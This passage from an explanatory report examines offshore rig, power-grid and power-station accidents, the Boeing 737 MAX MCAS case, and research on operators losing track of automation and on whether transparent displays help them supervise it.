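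Hardly anyone aboard had been able to learn this. ODECO's stated policy required 80 weeks on the rig before a labourer could start training as a ballast operator. Rathbun had served 12 weeks and his junior colleague 40, and neither had formal training in ballast control. A former operator with five and a half years in the job did not know that the rods existed. The toolpusher, who commanded the rig, knew nothing about the ballast system, and the master had joined 19 days earlier with no training in it. The commission found that no one on the rig fully understood the system.

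The training also assumed that the system was fail-safe. This was true when the panel had no power, but if the panel was wet and still live, stray current could open valves that nobody had selected. An operator who had learned only that the system was fail-safe had no reason to ask which failures that included.

The crews had also given up a margin of safety, apparently without realising it. The operating manual suggested keeping the tanks at the ends of the pontoons full and those in the middle empty, which would have left little room for water to flood the bow. Operators did roughly the opposite because it meant less pumping whenever they trimmed the rig. The NTSB thinks that following the manual might have prevented the loss. The crews lacked knowledge of the physical process, which a description of the valve logic would not have given them.

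The C-NLOPB's *Ocean Ranger Inquiry*, a summary by the regional offshore regulator, attributes the disaster to a chain of human error, inadequate design and poor management in a severe storm. The misunderstanding about the rods was the link in that chain by which a wet control panel led to the sinking.

### Scarabeo 8, thirty years later

On the afternoon of 4 September 2012, the semisubmersible Scarabeo 8 was drilling in the Barents Sea for Eni Norge when a ballast tank filled unintentionally. The rig tilted, an alarm sounded and the 140 people aboard mustered. MarineLink's *Barents Sea Drill Rig Stability Incident to be Investigated* gave the list as 5.7 degrees and reported that the crew restored normal conditions within an hour. The Petroleum Safety Authority Norway (now Havtil) later put the list at seven degrees. It rated the incident as serious, although nobody was hurt and there was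 no serious damage.

Preliminary findings pointed to incorrect operation of the equipment. According to the Barents Observer, Eni's own investigation concluded that the operator on duty was not competent enough to operate the ballast tanks, and that the routines for keeping competent people in the control room were inadequate. *Gransking Saipem*, the Petroleum Safety Authority Norway's report on the rig's owner, lists failings in several areas, including the company's processes for ensuring competence in safety-critical functions, its use of safety information and its management of risk.

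Scarabeo 8 clearly resembles the Ocean Ranger, but "insufficient competence" does not necessarily mean that the operator misunderstood the control logic. Incorrect operation includes the error of an operator who wrongly believes that a valve closes by itself and needs to learn the rule. It also includes selecting the wrong tank on the screen despite knowing the rule, a problem that practice or a clearer screen would address. The accident is good evidence that a company can put an unprepared person in charge of a safety-critical system decades after the lesson was available, but weaker evidence that a false belief about the logic caused the list.

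Better preparation would probably have prevented the incident, or at least shortened it. It is harder to say whether the incident could have become a disaster. Eni's head of information told the Barents Observer that there had never been any real danger, because a full ballast tank would tilt the rig by only 12 degrees and the rig could tolerate that. Eni had an obvious interest in saying so, but the claim does point to an important difference between the two rigs. The Ocean Ranger was reported to be listing by 10 to 15 degrees, at which storm waves could reach openings in its hull. How much harm an operator's mistake does depends on how far the rig's design allows it to tilt before the sea gets in.

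### When a vessel loses its position

The ballast operators on both rigs had some time to think, but an operator supervising dynamic positioning, in which thrusters automatically hold a vessel in place, may have less than a minute. Offshore vessels use dynamic positioning for drilling, supporting divers, lifting equipment and loading oil. Because losses of position have many different causes, Hogenboom, Rokseth and colleagues analyse how they develop in general in *Human Reliability and the Impact of Control Function Allocation in the Design*, a study from the Norwegian university NTNU. The researchers used a supplier's manual, observations in simulators and interviews with people who had from 15 to more than 20 years of experience with such systems.

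The automation runs in a continuous loop. A filter takes readings from position references, such as satellite receivers, and from wind and motion sensors. It removes noise and wave motion, and estimates where the vessel is and how it is moving. A controller compares this estimate with the position and heading the operator has chosen, and calculates the total force the thrusters must produce. A second program divides that force among the available thrusters, and a controller on each thruster delivers its share.

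The system also compares each sensor's reading with its own estimate and can reject the sensor as unreliable if the difference is too large. This prevents one faulty satellite receiver from driving the vessel off its position. But it also removes a warning sign, because the vessel stays where it should and nothing seems to need attention. The operator may have to click through several screens to find out that the system has dropped a sensor.

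Suppose a vessel has three position references and the system rejects one of them. An operator who misses the message, even one who knows the rejection rule, thinks that three independent sources agree when only two are in use. If one of those two drifts, the system has no third reference to show which is right.

Hogenboom and colleagues put the distance to an impact or a damaged well at roughly 40 to 100 metres during drilling and when loading oil from a production vessel. This often leaves the operator 30 to 60 seconds to notice the movement, find the cause, decide whether to override the system and do so. During supply or lifting work, a drift of a few metres can be too much, and the operator has only seconds.

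To override the system, an operator also has to understand its layers. The joystick bypasses the position controller but still relies on the program that divides the force among the thrusters, while the individual levers bypass both and command each thruster directly. The joystick may be enough if a bad position estimate is pushing the vessel away, but if the fault is in the division of force, the joystick command still passes through the faulty program. An operator who thinks of dynamic positioning as a single machine with an off switch could easily choose the wrong control.

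Hogenboom and colleagues cite a rate of 2.9 losses of position per 100,000 operating hours between 1993 and 2009, for the two equipment classes with built-in redundancy. At that rate, a vessel that had to hold position continuously would lose it about once every four years. Most losses do not end in a collision, but the frequency of collisions between shuttle tankers and floating production vessels still exceeds the usual acceptance limit of one in 10,000 per year. A combination of technical and human failures was the main immediate cause of nearly all these accidents between 1995 and 2015.

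Better understanding would have helped in some of these accidents, but operators had so little time that it could only have helped so much. The method that Hogenboom and colleagues use starts from a 1 per cent chance of human error in any task. In most cases they multiply this by 10 or 50 for lack of time alone, which gives 10 or 50 per cent before any allowance for stress, training or display design. The multipliers are ratings of typical operations, not counts of actual errors. They still suggest that understanding helps most before the vessel moves, when the operator chooses the settings and can still notice a missing sensor, because even an expert may react too late once the vessel is drifting towards a platform.

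### Ninety seconds on the British grid

Lightning struck a transmission line north of London at 16:52 on 9 August 2019. The line's protection correctly cleared the fault in about a tenth of a second, but two large generators and many small ones reduced their output or disconnected. Within about a minute and a half, more than a million customers had lost electricity. The unexpected behaviour came much more from the automation than from any person. The energy regulator Ofgem, a government committee and National Grid ESO, the company that balanced the grid at the time, all investigated.

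The largest loss was at Hornsea One, an offshore wind farm in the North Sea. Its controls responded to the brief dip in voltage with a growing oscillation, and protective systems then shut down most of the turbines, cutting output by 737 megawatts. At almost the same moment, the steam turbine at Little Barford, a gas-fired power station in Bedfordshire, tripped because its speed signals disagreed, removing another 244 megawatts.

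Little Barford's two gas turbines were still running, and their exhaust heat was producing steam that the steam turbine could no longer use. The steam went through a bypass to the condenser, where the pressure rose too far. The first gas turbine tripped automatically about a minute after the lightning. Staff then stopped the second by hand because of the rising pressure. Nothing in the official accounts suggests that the staff misunderstood the plant.

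National Grid ESO was holding about 1,000 megawatts of fast backup, enough to cover the largest single loss it expected. The loss of Hornsea and the steam turbine removed 981 megawatts, just within that figure. But the company estimated that small generators on local networks supplying about 500 megawatts also disconnected, because their own protection reacted to the disturbance. When the first gas turbine then tripped, the grid's frequency fell from its normal 50 hertz to 48.8, and automatic relays disconnected about 5 per cent of demand to save the rest of the system.

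Operators in the national control room expected large generators to stay connected through an ordinary lightning strike, as the grid's rules required. They were wrong that day, but no display in their room could have corrected them, because the fault lay in the control software at Hornsea, a wind farm owned by another company, Ørsted. Even if a display had explained the fault perfectly, they would have had only about a minute to replace several hundred megawatts. The engineers who designed, tested and approved Hornsea's controls were the ones who needed to understand them better. Ørsted changed the software soon afterwards.

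On the railway, the overhead lines kept their power, but a type of commuter train built by Siemens shut itself down when the supply frequency fell below 49 hertz. Drivers could restart some of these trains, but those with newer software stayed locked until a technician arrived with a laptop. Electricity was back for all customers within about 45 minutes, while passengers were stranded on trains for hours. Drivers of the locked trains could not move them, even if they knew why the trains had stopped and that the supply had recovered. Understanding the control logic would have made a difference earlier, if whoever approved the new software had asked what a driver would do after a lock-out.

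### Callide C4, and the limit of understanding

The problem at Callide C, a coal-fired power station in Queensland, began on 25 May 2021 while staff were connecting a new battery charger to the direct-current supply for unit C4. A power station depends on this supply when everything else fails, because it feeds the protection systems, the circuit breakers' controls and the emergency pumps that keep oil flowing to the bearings. According to an investigation by the engineering firm Brady Heywood, commissioned by the station's operator, CS Energy, the switching sequence reached a point where the new charger alone had to maintain the voltage.

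It failed to do so, and the voltage collapsed for about a second. The unit's main switchboard had protection designed to cut the power if an electrical arc formed. This protection responded to the collapse as if there were an arc, and disconnected the alternating-current supply as well. The charger needed that supply to work, so the unit now had neither alternating nor direct current. An automatic switch should have connected a backup source of direct current, but it had been out of service for months.

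The turbine no longer had steam to drive it, but the generator was still connected to the grid because the breakers that should have disconnected it had lost the power they needed to open. The generator therefore ran as a motor, and for 34 minutes the grid turned C4's shaft at close to full speed without working oil pumps to protect the bearings. The machine then broke apart. Nobody was hurt, but the electrical disturbance spread to other power stations, and nearly half a million customers lost power.

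Staff at Callide could see and do less than the crew of the Ocean Ranger, though in both cases a fault in a control supply destroyed the plant while people tried to work out what was happening. On the Ocean Ranger, the crew had hours in which to take the right action, which only required operating a switch. At Callide, the failure that endangered the turbine also removed the control room's normal view of the unit and its means of stopping it. Staff could not restart the oil pumps or disconnect the generator from their desks.

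The one possible way out left was for the grid company to open breakers at the substation where C4's connection joined the network. To ask for that, the staff had to realise that the generator was still connected and running as a motor, but they had lost most of the readings that would normally show this. Someone with exceptional knowledge of the electrical system might have worked it out from the sound of the machine and a call to the grid company, but it would be reckless to make a plant's safety depend on that.

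The people on shift mainly lacked information and the means to act. A lack of understanding did contribute, but earlier, when the work was planned. The engineers and managers had weeks to consider the plan, and needed to recognise that the sequence left one untested charger supporting the whole direct-current system, that the backup switch was out of service, and that a brief dip could disconnect the main supply too. Brady Heywood also criticised how the company managed process safety and the risks of technical changes.

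### What was missing in each case?

If someone with perfect knowledge of the control logic had been on shift on the Ocean Ranger during the last hour before the damage, they would have pulled out the rods or never put them in. At Callide, someone with the same knowledge would have understood the catastrophe but would not have had a reliable way to stop it.

"Wrong mental model" means somebody held a false belief about how the system worked. "Hidden logic" means the people affected had no practical way to know the rule in advance. For example, Boeing did not tell 737 MAX pilots about a function that could push the aircraft's nose down. "Missing information" means the people affected could not see the system's current state, whether or not they knew its rules. The last column covers people who could not act effectively because they had no controls or no time.

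| Case | Wrong mental model | Hidden logic | Missing information | No means of intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ocean Ranger | Probably: a rod would close a valve | No instructions for the rods | No green light for a valve held open by a rod | Only late, when the pumps could not empty the bow tanks |
| Scarabeo 8 | Possibly, behind the "insufficient competence" | Not established | Not established | No: the crew righted the rig within an hour |
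| Dynamic positioning | Sometimes, for example when choosing settings | Some interactions that nobody foresaw | A rejected sensor, several screens away | Often only seconds to act |
| British power cut | Control room expected generators to stay connected | Hornsea's response | Limited view of other companies' plant | No time on the grid, no reset for some train drivers |
| Callide C4 | Among those who planned the switching | Chain from voltage dip to loss of both supplies | Control room lost most of its view | No way to disconnect the unit from the control room |

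Only the Ocean Ranger strongly supports the idea that an operator's understanding can decide whether people live or die, and even there the panel helped sustain the mistaken belief. Training could have corrected what Rathbun taught Porter about the rods, but adding a green light to the panel, giving train drivers a reset and restoring Callide's control supply were jobs for designers. A company that responds to every such accident with more training will leave those design problems unfixed.

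The sorting also depends on hindsight. Investigators know the outcome, so the right action looks clearer to them than it did to the crew, and they can easily identify what the crew didn't know once someone has found the rods. Beliefs are especially hard to recover. The claim that the Ocean Ranger's crew misunderstood the rods rests on a colleague's earlier notebook, and nobody can ask Rathbun what he thought that night.

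Accident reports also cannot show how often understanding prevented harm. If an operator notices a rejected sensor and restores it before the vessel drifts, there is no accident to investigate. Suppose operators met a hundred such faults, understood and fixed 95 of them, and misread the other five. A collection of accident reports would contain only the five, and a reader might conclude that operators generally misunderstand their automation. Estimating how much understanding protects a plant would require records of how often faults occurred and what the operators did about all of them. Companies seldom publish such records, and may not have them. On 6 February 1982, nine days before it sank, the Ocean Ranger took on a list of about five degrees, and people ashore did not hear of it for several days. If the rig had survived the storm, the public would probably never have heard about the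 list.

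## Do operators lose track of capable automation, and does showing its logic help?

Accident reports contain little about the faults that operators noticed and fixed. Experiments can fill that gap because researchers plant the faults and record how every operator responds. For decades, researchers have used simulators to test whether people lose track of a process as automation takes over more of the work, and whether displaying the automation's logic helps them keep up. Results often differ between students and working operators, and between experiments on a single controller and those on software that runs a whole plant.

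### How a supervisor falls out of the loop

Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation*, a paper mainly about process plants, that the more advanced a control system is, the more crucial the operator's contribution may be. Designers automate the tasks they understand well and leave the operator with the rest, including situations nobody foresaw. An operator on an offshore platform might go months without controlling the export compressor by hand, then have to do it when the surge controller fails.

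Operators lose skills they don't use. An operator who controls a compressor by hand learns how fast the machine responds to fuel, how far the pressure lags behind and how close to surge it can safely run. Once an automatic controller takes over, nothing refreshes that knowledge. Bainbridge observed that the supervisors of early automated plants had once done the work manually, and that later generations could not be expected to have the same skills.

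Supervising also takes less thought about the readings. An operator choosing a fuel setting has to compare the pressure, exhaust temperature and surge margin and remember how they have changed, while one watching a controller choose it only has to see that nothing looks wrong. People generally remember what they have worked out better than what they have only seen, so the supervisor ends up with a poorer idea of what the machine has been doing, even with the same screen.

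Bainbridge cited studies in which even highly motivated people could not keep an effective watch for more than about half an hour when very little happened, and good automation makes the watch even duller. Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022) describe the result as the automation conundrum in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*. The more reliable the automation becomes, the less likely its supervisor is to notice critical information and intervene effectively.

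These losses may do no harm until the operator has to take over. Suppose dirt slowly builds up in the turbine's air compressor. The controller adds fuel to compensate and keeps the discharge pressure on target, so the reading the operator watches most closely looks normal. Weeks later, the exhaust reaches its temperature limit and the machine slows. Then a flow transmitter fails while the recycle valve is moving. The operator has seconds to work out the machine's state and control a valve they have not operated by hand since training.

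A person can also follow the process closely and still be wrong about what the automation is doing. Aviation researchers call this mode confusion. The pilot believes one mode is active when another is, so a familiar command has an unexpected effect. Pilots can select the autopilot, flight director and autothrottle independently, which gives eight combinations even if each is only on or off. A turbine operator makes the same kind of error by raising a pressure target that no longer governs the fuel.

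A company could respond by automating less, so that operators keep practising and thinking, or by keeping the automation and showing operators more of what it does. Van de Merwe and colleagues support showing more, citing an older argument that the trouble comes from inadequate feedback and not necessarily from the automation itself.

### Better routine work, worse recovery

A meta-analysis published in 2014 combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. The degree rises when software does more of a task, and when it moves from an early stage of the task to a later one. On the platform, the four stages might be collecting bearing readings, diagnosing a fault, deciding to reduce the load, and reducing it.

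The experiments measured such different things, and so few of them reported the size of their effects, that the analysts could not simply average the results. They ranked the conditions in each experiment by degree of automation and again by performance, and treated differences that were not statistically significant as ties. They then calculated Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings pair by pair. Without ties, the formula is

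τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Suppose an experiment compares manual control, advice and full automation. If performance improves at each step, all three pairs agree and tau is 1. If advice gives the best results and manual control the worst, two pairs agree and one disagrees, so tau is 1/3.

While the automation worked, people generally performed better with more of it (average tau of 0.51 across 16 experiments). When it broke down completely and they had to do the task by hand, those who had had more automation generally performed worse (−0.34 across nine experiments). Situation awareness also declined as automation increased (−0.29 across 11 experiments). The analysts called this trade-off the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree has farther to fall.

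The trade-off was much steeper in the six experiments in which the software went from analysing information to choosing actions. The averages were 0.68 for routine work and −0.90 after a breakdown, although the second figure appears to come from only two of the six. The platform's fault predictor is safer in this respect as long as it only reports a likely fault. If a new version recommended cutting the load to 80 per cent, the operator would no longer have to work out how to respond to the fault and, on this evidence, would cope worse when the software failed.

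Ranking discards the size of an effect. A half-second delay and a wrecked compressor count the same if both are statistically significant, and an experiment too small to detect a real difference counts as a tie. The analysts accepted these limits because they would otherwise have had to exclude many of the studies.

### The same question with working operators

Only four of the 18 experiments used participants other than students, and in one of those four, military personnel worked on a task outside their expertise. Greg Jamieson, of the University of Toronto, and Gyrd Skraaning, of Norway's Institute for Energy Technology, raise this objection in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, basing it on twenty years of research with realistic simulators, much of it at the institute's laboratory in Halden. They accept that the lumberjack effect may predict how people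 perform on simple tasks that a student can learn in a few hours, but doubt that it predicts what a trained crew will do in a complicated plant.

Jamieson and Skraaning (2018), in *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, reanalysed data from four older nuclear simulator studies. In a 2009 study, automation started up a whole plant, from cold to 50 per cent reactor power, and the operators helped when something failed. The operators had never worked with such automation, so the researchers expected to find them out of the loop. The researchers searched the performance scores, situation awareness measures, video, simulator logs and interviews, and a process expert pressed a button whenever a crew seemed to lose track. They found 17 probable cases, against 127 in which the operators were in the loop. After experts had examined the 17 more closely, Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the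 expected deterioration was absent.

After working with data from 1998, Jamieson and Skraaning doubted that anyone can measure the degree of automation in a real plant. Two process experts and a nuclear engineer had classified six scenarios by how much automation they involved. Jamieson and Skraaning tried to confirm the classifications by counting and timing the actions of interlocks, controllers, protections and automatic programs, and the manual actions operators took in their place. Almost any classification was possible, depending on the formula. The platform's turbine would pose the same problem. A calm hour with one controller constantly at work could score higher than a start-up with many brief automatic steps if the formula counts minutes, but lower if it counts actions.

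The other two studies, both from 2002, tested software that carries out steps of an operating procedure. At the French utility EDF, participants did routine work more efficiently with automated procedures, but their performance after failures, their situation awareness and their workload did not change. At Halden, an experiment with four levels of automation found no effect on task performance or workload, but situation awareness rose with automation, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts. In a test for a steady trend across the four levels, the level of automation accounted for about 30 per cent of the variation left after other known influences were set aside (partial eta squared = 0.30), which is a large effect.

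Jamieson and Skraaning compare these two experiments with the four from the meta-analysis. The table gives Kendall's tau for each, and a dash means they list no value.

| Participants and setting | Routine performance | Manual performance after a breakdown | Situation awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military personnel, drone task outside their expertise | −0.82 | – | 0 |
| Active-duty military personnel, futuristic laboratory task | 0 | – | 0 |
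| Air traffic controllers, medium-fidelity simulator | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Airline pilots, full-scope simulator | 1 | – | – |
| EDF procedure experiment, full-scope simulator | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Halden procedure experiment, full-scope simulator | 0 | – | 1 |

The table does not show the lumberjack pattern, but it lacks most of the figures needed to detect it. Only two experiments have a value for manual performance after a breakdown. One is the EDF experiment. Jamieson and Skraaning acknowledge that most of its participants were engineers who worked alone, although their summary table calls them licensed operators. The result for routine work, F(2, 10) = 6.80, is consistent with six people each working under three conditions. With so few people, the researchers could easily have missed a real decline after failures.

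The argument for not assuming the lumberjack effect in plants is therefore stronger than the argument that it doesn't occur there. A designer cannot use the laboratory figure of −0.34 to predict how a platform crew will recover from a failed surge controller, and a company cannot conclude from one small experiment with engineers and one with air traffic controllers that its operators will recover well.

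Jamieson and Skraaning wrote their first critique in reply to David Kaber, whose experiments are among the 18. By their account, Kaber accepts that the findings conflict and that researchers should study realistic work, but wants to keep the levels of automation and describe them in finer detail. He considers them useful to designers, who have nothing better, and points to the levels of driving automation adopted by SAE, the engineering society. Jamieson and Skraaning reply that researchers have had 65 years to show that the idea works, and that more detail won't help if the concept is faulty. More detail would also require more data on human performance than anyone is likely to collect.

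They add two examples from industry. Several airlines first gave their pilots a fixed hierarchy of automation levels but dropped it with experience, because pilots combine the functions in ways that do not fit a hierarchy. At a 2014 workshop on automated drilling, a chief software architect from the oilfield company Schlumberger asked whether anyone there found the levels useful, and nobody said yes. The workshop response is weak evidence, but the airlines' practical reason for changing their policies also applies to the turbine, because an operator who knows only that it is "highly automated" does not know which calculation sets the fuel valve. Kaber's position is easier to defend at the start of a design, when a company has to decide whether a new tool should only diagnose faults or also choose the response.

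### Goals, reasons and predictions

Companies rarely return to manual control, so most research on remedies concerns what the automation should show operators. Much of it uses the Situation-Awareness Agent-Based Transparency model, developed for military software agents (programs that pursue a goal with some independence). *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* describes the model's three levels. Level 1 shows the automation's goals, intentions and proposed actions, Level 2 the reasoning behind them, and Level 3 the expected outcome and its uncertainty.

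On the platform, an advisory system at Level 1 might display "reduce load to 80 per cent". At Level 2 it would add that the bearing temperature has risen by 6 °C at constant load and that vibration has increased. At Level 3 it would also predict that, if the operator accepts the reduction, the bearing will probably last until the spare arrives, and it would show how uncertain that prediction is.

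Skraaning and colleagues argue that it would be premature to treat the model as validated. They found the strongest evidence of benefits for task performance and trust, but even that was inconsistent. Effects on workload were mostly insignificant, and the few significant effects on situation awareness were small. Designers also disagreed about which information belongs to which level, even within the laboratory that proposed the model, so two experiments on Level 2 may have tested quite different screens. Skraaning and colleagues want future experiments to include a baseline condition. Because each level includes the information from the levels below it, an experiment in which people do better at Level 3 cannot show whether they needed the reasons as well as the prediction, or only the prediction.

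At the other extreme, a designer can hide a function completely, as Boeing did on the 737 MAX. The aircraft had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted higher and farther forward, which made it easier for pilots to climb too steeply. Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that pushed the nose down during manual flight when a sensor indicated too steep an angle. Boeing considered a warning light for MCAS failures but later combined it with another system's failure light. According to Skraaning and colleagues, Boeing wrongly assumed MCAS was fail-safe and left it out of the flight crew manual and the training for the new model. Boeing's meeting minutes recorded a concern that emphasising MCAS as a new function could mean more certification and training.

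In two crashes that killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, faulty sensors activated Boeing's MCAS software, and the pilots fought it without being able to see what it was doing. By some accounts, Boeing told pilots about the function after the first crash, which suggests that knowing a function exists helps little if the cockpit does not show when it is acting. Skraaning and colleagues wonder whether MCAS might have been safe with consistent readings from several sensors. But hiding a function removes the operator as a check on it, so a hidden function needs much stronger evidence of reliability than one sensor could give.

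### Three experiments with nuclear crews

The best evidence from plant operators comes from *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019), which tested transparent displays with licensed crews in full-scope nuclear simulators. Two experiments concerned component-level automation: interlocks, controllers, protections, limitations (which keep values within the normal operating range) and programs that switch groups of equipment on or off in sequence. The crews ran the plant and dealt with disturbances. The transparent version showed automatic activity next to the component concerned, had separate detailed displays for controllers and programs, and gave spoken and visual messages about what the automation was doing.

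In the third experiment, an agent that executed procedures for the whole plant performed a cold start-up while the operators monitored it and intervened when it stopped. In the less transparent version, they had to infer its progress from the process readings. The more transparent version added two displays of the agent's past, current and planned actions.

The review by van de Merwe and colleagues reports the effect of greater transparency on each measure:

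| Measure | Experiment 1: components | Experiment 2: components | Experiment 3: plant-wide agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situation awareness | No difference | Better | No difference |
| Mental workload | Lower | Lower | No difference |
| Response to disturbances | Faster | Faster | No clear benefit |
| Detecting process deviations | Better | Better | Worse |
| Achieving goals, such as completing a start-up | Better | Better | No difference |

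The messages in the first experiment told crews what equipment had failed, while those in the second could also explain why. Situation awareness improved only in the second, so reasons may have helped crews more than status alone. However, both experiments measured situation awareness with a self-rating questionnaire, which van de Merwe and colleagues suspect measures confidence more than awareness. The faster responses are stronger evidence, and crews in the first experiment responded faster without being told why the equipment had failed.

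Transparency failed to help with the agent. Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest this may be because operators had to monitor both the agent and the process, and the separate displays drew their attention away from the process. Skraaning and colleagues similarly cite the experiment as an example of the overload they warn about.

Jamieson's slides from a 2011 meeting, reproduced in Johnsen's *Visualisering og grensesnitt* (2011), describe what appears to be the same agent. One display used circles to show the agent's status and planned activities, and another showed each part of the start-up procedure as a sector. If the agent met a problem, it paused and held the plant in its current state until the operator pressed "Continue". Operators liked the design and said it gave a good overview and helped them predict what would happen. The displays also increased their trust in the automation. But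 when the agent was on hold and operators most needed to understand its strategy, they found it unclear.

Higher trust combined with poorer detection is worrying because an operator who likes a display and trusts the agent has less reason to look elsewhere. The result also complicates Jamieson and Skraaning's conclusion that nobody fell out of the loop in 2009, because an operator who completes the start-up but misses more deviations along the way has arguably lost track of part of the process. The slides link the poorer detection to the agent's presence, while the review links it to the extra displays, so it is hard to tell which was responsible.

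Skraaning and Jamieson advise developers not to assume that transparency works for agents as it does for components. The advice is sensible, but the experiments do not prove that agents are the problem. The third experiment changed the type of automation, but it also moved much of the information onto separate screens, and its operators had no experience with automation that controlled a whole plant. To separate these causes, researchers would have to test the same agent with its activities shown on the ordinary process displays and with crews who had used it for months.

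For the platform, these results support showing the active fuel calculation beside the fuel valve and the surge margin beside the recycle valve. They give much less support to buying a start-up agent with its own dashboard. Model predictive control lies between the two because it moves many targets at once but does not carry out procedures. In a 2002 case study, also in Johnsen's collection, Guerlain, Jamieson and others found that the usual displays for such controllers, tables of numbers spread over several pages, did not help operators monitor the controller or diagnose its problems. They designed graphical displays instead, to make the controller's workings easier to understand.

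### Experiments with automated advice

Most transparency experiments are further from plant work. Van de Merwe and colleagues found 1,575 distinct studies published between 2000 and early 2021, but only 17 met their criteria. Nine of these were military, and only the Halden paper was about nuclear plants. Participants responded to the automation's proposals in six studies, supervised it and sometimes took over in five, and only monitored it in six.

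Transparency most clearly helped people judge proposals. In three studies, people accepted more of the correct proposals and rejected more of the wrong ones, while a fourth found no effect. None of the six studies of proposals found a change in workload. Results for supervision were moderately positive, with Halden's third experiment as the main exception. Results for monitoring were unclear, partly because participants who only watch do little that researchers can score. Only two of the 17 studies found that transparency increased workload. In one, the increase was mainly on the physical effort scale, probably because participants had more text to read.

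Researchers at the University of Western Australia have since studied advice in more detail, using simulated missions with uninhabited vehicles. A participant typically compares plans and decides whether to follow the automation's recommendation. Tatasciore and Loft varied two kinds of information, the reasoning behind the advice and the automation's own estimate of how likely each recommendation was to be right. They reported in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) that showing the reasoning helped participants use the automation more accurately, but showing the confidence estimate did not. Adding "87 per cent confident" to a bearing warning may therefore not help an operator decide whether to believe it.

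In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025) examined whether people should choose for themselves how much to see, an attractive option for a control room, where one operator might want every reading and another only the recommendation. More transparency made people more accurate, but choosing the level gave no advantage over a fixed setting.

Not every experiment on advice found an improvement in accuracy. In *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* (2023), more transparency left accuracy and workload unchanged, but participants checked the automation less. It also removed the extra time that they took to decide on high-risk missions without it. The paper counts less checking and faster decisions as benefits, which they are when the advice is sound and time is short. But on the platform, an explanation may repeat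 a fault in the data. If a temperature sensor has drifted, an advisory system that displays "bearing temperature up 6 °C" is showing its reasoning accurately, but the temperature is wrong, and the operator can discover this only by checking another reading.

### Why the evidence looks stronger in some summaries than in others

The most favourable summary is a meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues. *Transparent systems, opaque results* reports that the meta-analysis found a large positive effect of transparency on accuracy, a medium one on speed, and an increase in situation awareness. It covered both normal operation and automation failures. Skraaning and colleagues, by contrast, considered the evidence for the three-level model inconsistent and the Halden results a reason for caution. In 2020 they reported that their colleague Rajabiyazdi had begun another meta-analysis, intended to produce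 an open database of experiments. Other researchers could use the database to check how much the result depends on which experiments are included.

The studies disagree partly because their tasks differ. In an advice experiment, the participant judges one proposal, the researcher knows the right answer, and the display shows the information needed to find it. A nuclear crew in a simulator has hundreds of readings and must decide which ones deserve attention. Extra information about the automation competes with those readings for the crew's attention. A large average effect from advice tasks can therefore be correct and still be weak evidence about a start-up agent.

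The participants differ too. Twelve of the 17 studies in van de Merwe and colleagues' review used students or other people without expertise in the task, and sample sizes ranged from 10 to 176. Newcomers may gain a lot from an explanation that an experienced operator could have worked out from the process. Experts may instead gain more, because they know enough to spot a bad reason. The existing comparisons don't show which group gains more, because the experiments with experts usually used different tasks.

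Newer experiments use more professionals. In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload*, van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues had 34 nautical navigators interpret information from an autonomous system for avoiding collisions and groundings. The task is close to real work on a ship's bridge, but it tests understanding more than the ability to take over. A 2026 study by USAARL, the US Army's aeromedical research laboratory, addresses takeover more directly. Each of its 24 aviators performed four sessions with automation that adjusted to their workload. The researchers combined transparent or opaque displays with voluntary or forced handoffs, and measured workload, situation awareness and trust. The forced condition is more relevant to plants, where a failing controller usually forces the handoff, but the aviators worked on a general laboratory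 task and did not fly.

The choice of outcome matters most. Sargent and colleagues also found that transparency made people depend more on the automation. That is desirable if they now follow good advice they used to ignore, and dangerous if they also follow bad advice. A single accuracy score can hide the difference. Suppose the platform's predictor issues 100 warnings, of which 80 are right and 20 false, and operators respond in one of these invented ways:

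| Display | Right warnings accepted | False warnings rejected | Correct decisions out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 64 of 80 | 10 of 20 | 74 |
| Transparent, operators judge better | 72 of 80 | 14 of 20 | 86 |
| Transparent, operators simply agree more | 76 of 80 | 4 of 20 | 80 |

In the last row, accuracy rises from 74 to 80 per cent even though the operators catch fewer than half as many false warnings as before. They have gained automation bias, but accuracy rises because most of the warnings were right. If only 40 of the 100 warnings were right, the same shift towards agreement would lower accuracy from 62 to 50 per cent. *Transparent Automated Advice* notes that transparency made decisions less accurate in some experiments because people became more inclined to agree, although most experiments found an improvement.

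In three studies, people got better at both accepting correct proposals and rejecting wrong ones. To find out whether a new display improves both, a company would have to include many false warnings in its simulator tests and count the decisions on them separately. The tests should also include bearing faults that the predictor misses.

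## How can an automated decision be explained to the person on shift?

How the automation reached its decision determines what the operator can usefully see. A trip follows fixed rules, so the control room can display exactly which rule acted. A predictive controller compares a forecast with limits, and a learned fault detector has no readable rule. Any explanation can fail by misdescribing the software, or by correctly describing software that is wrong about the machine.

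### Why did the turbine trip?

Engineers set out trip logic in a cause-and-effect table, with a row for each condition and a column for each action. A simplified one for the platform's turbine might look like this:

| Condition | Start backup oil pump | Shut fuel valve | Open recycle valve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lubricating oil pressure low | X | | |
| Lubricating oil pressure very low | X | X | X |
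| Power turbine overspeed | | X | X |
| Discharge temperature very high | | X | X |

An operator can read along a row to predict what will happen next, or down a column to list everything that could have shut the fuel valve. A similar list works for interlocks. If the turbine will not start, a screen can show why by marking the one unmet condition, such as an exhaust still above 204 °C.

The table describes the design, though, not the machine's present state. It often leaves out timers, and it does not show whether a technician has bypassed an input for testing. A printed copy may also be older than the logic in the controller.

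After a trip, the operator usually has too many alarms to read. Closing the fuel valve puts out the flame, slows both shafts and lowers the discharge pressure, and each of these changes can raise an alarm within seconds. First-out indication picks out the trip condition that acted first and keeps it on the screen until someone resets the system.

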